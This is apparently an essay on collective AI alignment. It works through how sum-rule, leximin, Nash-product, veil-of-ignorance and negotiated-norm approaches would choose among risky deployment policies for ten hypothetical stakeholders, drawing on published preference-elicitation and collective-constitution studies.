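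The program must be able to maximise weighted sums, in which some people count more than others. On the policy scale, if the tenth stakeholder counts about 13.7 times as much as each cautious one, Staged and Fast have the same weighted total and Hold has a lower one. The program returns Staged if that weight is slightly smaller and Fast if it is slightly larger. The leximin lottery mixes these two policies, choosing Fast with a probability of 0.27. Dividing the weighted total that Staged and Fast share by the sum of all ten weights gives 0.603, which is also everyone's expected score in the lottery.

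The algorithm finds a full leximin solution in rounds. It first maximises the lowest expected utility. It then keeps that guarantee while maximising the sum of the two lowest, then the three lowest, and so on until it has included everyone. This produces a manageable list of policies with a probability for each, even if the number of possible policies is enormous.

The method also works with a program that finds only approximate solutions. If the program always reaches at least 90% of the best weighted sum, the resulting lottery is at least as good under leximin as any other lottery would be if everyone's expected utility from that other lottery were reduced to 90%. Hartman and colleagues apply the method to dividing goods, admitting groups to an event with limited places and choosing public projects within a budget, but not to training AI systems. The method removes one practical reason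 for preferring the sum rule, but only for people who accept a lottery and judge fairness ex ante.

### Heart transplants

A language model's reward score measures whether people like a piece of text, so it is weak evidence of what risks they would accept from a policy. The 2026 heart-transplant study, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, comes closer to measuring this. Its participants compared the overall results of a system for allocating hearts, such as deaths on the waiting list, health after transplants, geographic convenience and equity. An algorithm then searched for the policy that best achieved the goals they chose. Many earlier studies instead asked which of two patients should get an organ, and the paper argues that such questions mix up the goals of the system with the means of reaching them.

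Participants answered an average of about 40 questions, and each answer ruled out some of the possible weights in that person's utility. The researchers justify using a weighted sum partly by proving that, without such a restriction, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of goals. They also asked language models to predict each participant's choices from that person's earlier answers and written explanations. No model was more accurate than the weighted sums.

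The researchers then searched for the policy with the highest average utility. Their policy achieved 95% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have, compared with 66% for current US policy. These figures show that the search worked well, but not that averaging was the right way to combine people's preferences, because they measure success by that same average. The optimised policy was also better than the current one on nearly every goal, so many other rules would probably favour it too. The researchers mention other aggregation rules as possible future work.

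Participants' answers still couldn't show their attitudes to risk, because they compared only fixed sets of results. Someone might prefer 100 deaths for certain to an even chance of 50 or 140, because 140 would be so terrible. A weighted sum ranks the gamble higher, since it averages 95 deaths. If the same person compared only fixed numbers of deaths, she would always choose the smaller number, and her answers wouldn't reveal this caution. To choose among Hold, Staged and Fast by either the sum rule or leximin, a developer would therefore also have to ask people about gambles.

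## What must a collective alignment process settle before it applies a rule?

Before asking people about gambles, a developer has to decide whom to ask, what they should consider when they answer, and which policies are open to discussion. Any of these decisions can change which policy the ten stakeholders get.

### Who counts, and as a person or as a group?

When a developer can't ask everyone an AI system affects, Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample, letting stakeholders elect representatives, or letting them pass their vote to someone they trust. Small children and animals can't answer questions, so somebody has to speak for them.

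A representative sample suits the sum rule better than leximin. Suppose one person in a thousand resembles the tenth stakeholder and everyone else is cautious. A random sample of 100 people has a 90% chance of including nobody like the tenth. The sum rule picks Hold whether or not the sample includes such a person. On the outcome scale, leximin picks Fast if the sample includes even one and Hold otherwise. A developer who wants to protect the worst off therefore has to look for them deliberately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the people whom a harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. But the developer has to judge who those people are before hearing from them.

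The next decision is whether to count people or groups. If the nine cautious stakeholders form one group, the tenth forms another, and each group counts once, the totals on the outcome scale are 1.29 for Hold, 1.55 for Staged and 1.80 for Fast. The sum rule then picks Fast instead of Staged, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the cautious nine live in five countries and each country counts as a group, the totals are 5.25, 5.45 and 5.40, and the sum rule picks Staged again. Groups can also alter leximin's choice, as they did when the tenth's group included five cautious people.

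Counting people avoids this problem, but it can hide systematic errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other choose answer A. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall figure of 50%. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but a developer who divides people by age, gender and religion at once may have only a few answers from each group.

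### Which preferences count?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own life, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral views. Suppose each cautious stakeholder would give slow progress a utility of 0.9 if she thought only of herself, but gives it 0.99 because she also worries about others. If the process counts welfare preferences, the average utility of slow progress is 0.84 and the sum rule picks Fast. If it counts all-things-considered preferences, the average is 0.921 and the sum rule picks Staged.

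A good reason to count only welfare preferences is that it avoids double counting. If Ann's utility includes concern for Ben, the total counts Ben's interests in both his utility and hers, so people with many sympathisers get extra weight. But leaving out moral views may discard the main reason people oppose a risky policy. A process could ask for both welfare preferences and moral views, use the moral views to decide which policies are acceptable, and then use the sum rule or leximin to settle conflicts of interest over the acceptable policies.

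A person's preferences may also reflect poor information or low expectations, since people often adapt to what is available to them. If the tenth stakeholder had given up hope of a cure and reported a utility of 0.9 for slow progress, the sum rule would pick Hold, and leximin on the outcome scale would pick Staged. The tenth would lose influence by being resigned to the illness. A developer could instead estimate what people would want if they were better informed, but resignation isn't always a factual mistake, and the developer could use the estimate to replace an inconvenient answer with one it prefers. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same worry about correcting people's answers for psychological biases.

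An AI system learns from preferences as some method records them, and the choice of method can affect what it learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to gender-related prompts. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. The researchers then trained models on the ratings in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxic language about 53% more than using the majority's rating did, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. These choices had larger effects than whether the ratings came from women or men, liberals or conservatives, or White or Black participants. Another language model scored the results, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The choice of rating scale may therefore matter more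 than the choice of raters, even if the scale is chosen only for convenience.

### Which policies are ruled out beforehand?

A process may exclude policies that violate someone's rights or are too dangerous, whatever their totals. If the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of disaster, the process excludes Fast. Both rules then choose Staged on the outcome scale.

On the policy scale, the result depends on whether the developer excludes Fast before or after setting the scale. If the scale covers all three policies, leximin still picks Staged. If the developer removes Fast first, only two policies remain, so leximin amounts to counting votes and picks Hold by nine to one. The safety limit was meant only to remove the most dangerous policy, but applying it first also reverses the ranking of the other two.

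With a limit of 1%, Hold is the only policy left and no rule is needed. Whoever sets the limit can therefore have more power than whoever chooses between the sum rule and leximin. This is a reason to set limits openly, but not to avoid them. If people think nobody should impose a 10% chance of disaster on others without their consent, a limit expresses that view better than a small change in their utilities.

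### How can anyone measure preferences about rare disasters?

The cautious stakeholders' utility of 0.99 comes from a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people misjudge low and high probabilities. Suppose a cautious stakeholder would accept a 5% chance of disaster if she judged it accurately, but treats a stated 1% as though it were 5%. The interviewer would then record her utility as 0.99 instead of 0.95, and she would appear to prefer Hold when she narrowly prefers Staged. If all nine made this mistake, correcting it would change the sum rule's choice on the policy scale from Hold to Staged.

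One way to avoid asking about very small probabilities is to ask about an outcome in between, such as a serious but temporary setback. Suppose she finds slow progress as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of great gain and a 10% chance of the setback, and the setback as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of great gain and a 10% chance of disaster. The setback then has a utility of 0.9, and slow progress has a utility of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, found without asking her about a 1% chance. Even if both answers are off by 0.05 in the same direction, the utility of slow progress stays between about 0.978 and 0.998, so she still prefers Hold.

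The calculation assumes that she satisfies Independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that people often violate. If she doesn't, the indirect questions and the direct one may give different utilities, so the developer should decide which to use before seeing which policy each supports. Neither method measures how someone would feel about a disaster unlike anything that has happened before.

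Some people can't or won't answer. Conitzer and colleagues cite research by McElfresh and colleagues in which people became indecisive when their answers about kidney allocation had moral consequences. A developer could treat a refusal to accept any chance of disaster as a utility of 1 for slow progress. Under the sum rule, that adds only 0.01 to what a cautious stakeholder already contributes to Hold, so an answer that meant "never do this" would barely count. The developer could instead treat the refusal as a request for a safety limit. That would respect what the stakeholder meant, but if one request were enough, anyone could block every policy that carries some risk.

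### Whose probabilities, and who may change the rule?

A process must also decide whether to take its risk estimates from experts, stakeholders or both. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people with more experience should count for more, which would violate anonymity. Giving them more weight is easier to defend for probabilities than for values. An engineer may know better than a patient how likely a system is to fail, but has no special knowledge of how much a delayed cure should matter. If the same experts supply both the probabilities and the utilities, the process can't give them extra weight on one without giving it on the other.

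The process also needs a way to correct its mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, as an evolving document, with a process for modifying individual parts as the company learns from use and feedback. This works for rules about how a chatbot answers, since a bad rule can be replaced next month, but it works less well for deployment, where a new rule can't undo a disaster. Hold keeps more options open than Fast does, and the utilities won't reflect this unless the description of slow progress includes the chance to choose again later.

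People can also abuse the freedom to revise the rule. A developer who knows everyone's utilities can make Hold, Staged or Fast win by choosing the rule and the scale. Fixing both before collecting the utilities prevents this. Changes could then apply only to later decisions, so nobody could change the rule to get their way in the current one.

### Choosing a rule is also a collective choice

People who disagree about policies will probably disagree about the rule as well, and they need a way to settle that. Suppose the ten stakeholders vote on the rule after working out which policy each rule selects. Their vote repeats their disagreement about policies. The nine vote for the sum rule on the policy scale because it selects Hold, and the tenth votes for leximin on the outcome scale because it selects Fast.

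Applying one of the rules to the choice of rule doesn't help either. If people care only about results, choosing a rule amounts to choosing the policy it leads to. Leximin on the outcome scale ranks Fast first and the sum rule on the policy scale ranks Hold first, so each selects itself. The other two combinations both rank Staged first, so each selects a rule that leads to Staged. Every rule therefore ranks its own result first, which gives us no reason to prefer one rule to another.

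A vote on procedures also needs a voting method. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which each option wins under a different well-known method. The Borda rule picks C, and ranked pairs picks B. Instant runoff eliminates C for having the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B. A higher vote could choose among these methods, but it would also need a voting method.

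Political theorists usually stop this regress by looking for a procedure that people can accept as fair even when they dislike the result. Gabriel (2020) applies that idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true moral principles.

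### What do people choose behind a veil of ignorance?

Rawls's veil of ignorance is one such procedure, because people who don't know their own position can't favour themselves. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees, with more trees in some fields than in others. The participant chose whether the group's AI assistant would follow the principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or that of collecting as many trees as possible. Under the second principle, the assistant helped the players in the richest fields, where it could harvest more. Some participants chose before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

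The table compares their odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, where odds are the chance of choosing that principle divided by the chance of not choosing it.

| Study | Participants recruited | What was different | Odds behind the veil, relative to odds with position known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times (95% interval 2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 times (1.5 to 4.5) |
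| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 times (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference |

Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Their answers are informative when the old principle no longer helped the person who had chosen it. In the second study, 66% of people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of those who chose behind the veil and 33% of those who knew their position kept to it.

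In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and political views for even less. This is some evidence against the theory that people behind a veil help the worst off mainly because they fear being in that position. It isn't conclusive, because participants gave their reasons after choosing and may have mentioned fairness to justify their choice.

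The studies show that hiding people's positions makes them more willing to help the disadvantaged, but are weaker evidence for leximin. Participants had only two principles to choose from, and Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. The fifth study suggests that the wording mattered too, since the effect disappeared when the principles had no descriptions.

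Choosing a deployment policy is also much harder than sharing out trees. Everyone could count the trees, so it was obvious who was worst off. Nobody had to compare a sick person's need for a cure with other people's fear of disaster, and the assistant could only add to people's harvests. Putting the ten stakeholders behind a veil can stop them from choosing a rule that favours themselves, but we would first have to describe the positions they might occupy. That means deciding who counts and what makes one position worse than another.

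### Deliberation and the fair treatment of claims

In deliberation, people explain their views to each other before they decide. This could help the ten stakeholders in ways that a vote can't, because the nine might learn that the tenth is dying, or the tenth might learn that the nine fear for their children as well as themselves. Some disagreements would disappear because they rested on a misunderstanding. Others would remain, and the group would then need a rule for ending the discussion. If the rule requires unanimity, anyone who prefers the existing situation can preserve it by prolonging the discussion.

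Gabriel and Keeling (2025) describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count them among those who avoid a universal account of which consequences are better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own test is whether a system's goals can be justified to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This test allows treating a patient's claim differently from an investor's, even if both give slow progress a utility of 0.3. It would probably also rule out choosing the scale after seeing the results. But the nine could reasonably object to a 10% chance of disaster, and the tenth to dying for lack of a treatment. The test limits the reasons people may give, but someone still has to judge which of these two serious objections is stronger.

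### How have real processes combined people's answers?

Two of the best-documented attempts to gather public views on how AI systems should behave are the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) and the survey in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

| | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries |
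| Who was left out | People unfamiliar with generative AI | People who could not read English |
| What they judged | Short statements about how a chatbot should behave | Four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| How their views were combined | By multiplying two groups' rates of agreement | By no stated rule |
| Who made the final choices | The researchers | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

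Huang and colleagues at the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic wanted to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements, and could add their own after voting on 30. An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did.

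This is the Nash product with groups as the units and rates of agreement in place of utilities. Suppose 80% of participants are in the first group and 20% in the second. If 95% of the first group and 70% of the second support a statement, it has 90% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and ranks higher. The researchers chose this method to prevent a majority from overriding a minority.

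The result depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B support one statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 80% of A and 92% of B support another, it scores 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736 and ranks higher. If the algorithm instead divides A into two like-minded groups, the scores become 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.589, so the order reverses. Dividing a group gives its members more influence, even though they still agree with each other.

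The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing constitution contained. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They say no cut-off was uniquely correct, and that this and other choices, such as how to merge similar statements and reword them as instructions, could affect how well the principles represented the public. They had already removed some statements, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which they excluded because the model had no means of doing so.

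Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. But it reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. They think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may want an AI system to be impartial rather than repeat their own views, so a system that closely matches public opinion doesn't necessarily follow the public's wishes.

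After earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, OpenAI had participants rank answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their rankings. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In one method for reducing the disagreements, a model proposed changes to the document and kept those that increased agreement with participants' rankings. This favours changes that suit many people, as a count of votes would. In the other method, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals.

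OpenAI's internal reviewers then accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The reviewers also considered risks that individual answers couldn't show, such as large-scale manipulation, which was reasonable because participants judged each prompt separately. But the review let the company overrule the public, which had no veto in return. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants.

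Neither process had to choose between the sum rule and leximin, because each looked mainly for views that most people shared. OpenAI left disagreements among its participants for later research. Huang and colleagues selected statements that both groups supported, and found little polarisation among the statements. Looking for shared views is a sensible way to start writing rules for a chatbot, but it would not settle a conflict like the one over Hold, Staged and Fast. If the nine and the tenth were the two opinion groups, Hold and Fast would probably both score 0. Staged's score would depend on whether people pressed "agree" for their second choice. Neither process asked people about gambles or how likely they thought a disaster was.

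AI systems may also help people negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Tessler and colleagues (2024), whose system, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that members of a group might all accept. Conitzer and colleagues describe a related approach in which a model learns to predict how each person would rate a set of possible answers, and a simulated vote based on those predictions picks the winner. This makes it easy to consult everyone on every question. However, the model may predict some people's ratings less accurately than others', and the developer must still choose the voting rule.

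### Would negotiated norms avoid the problem?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that stakeholders negotiate norms specific to an AI system's role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without harming others. Many disagreements then become irrelevant, because people who want different things from life can still agree on how a car should behave at a junction.

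The approach also has practical advantages. A system that follows a limited set of norms needs much less information about people than one that maximises their total utility. Ordinary people can discuss broad requirements more easily than the details of training. Nobody has to be impartially benevolent, because companies and users with their own interests can all gain from norms that prevent conflict. And the norms get their authority from the agreement itself.

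The main difficulty is that agreed norms still conflict when someone applies them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to recent findings that in a substantial portion of the comparisons used to train language models, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), the people who label these comparisons have a great deal of unexamined discretion over which principle takes priority. In Constitutional AI, a language model does much of the labelling, so even a constitution written by the public leaves the hardest cases to the model. The stakeholders could add a norm about which principle takes priority, but they would have to agree on that too.

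Negotiators also start from unequal positions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits relative to a fair starting point, or that it may have to meet a stronger test and be justifiable to each person. The ten stakeholders' dispute includes the starting point, because what happens if they fail to agree can determine which policy they get, as it did under the Nash product. Someone therefore has to choose that default before the negotiation begins.

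Defenders of negotiated norms can fairly answer that the sum rule and leximin have the same problem, since people must agree on a scale before they can use either. Agreeing on norms does seem easier for most of what AI systems do, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect. Norms about honesty, privacy or testing could settle many questions without anyone measuring utilities. A norm requiring the developer to test a system before wide release might exclude Fast with everyone's consent, if the tenth person were promised early access to treatments in return. But if the negotiators can't find such a bargain, they still have to decide how much risk nine people should bear so that one can be cured sooner.
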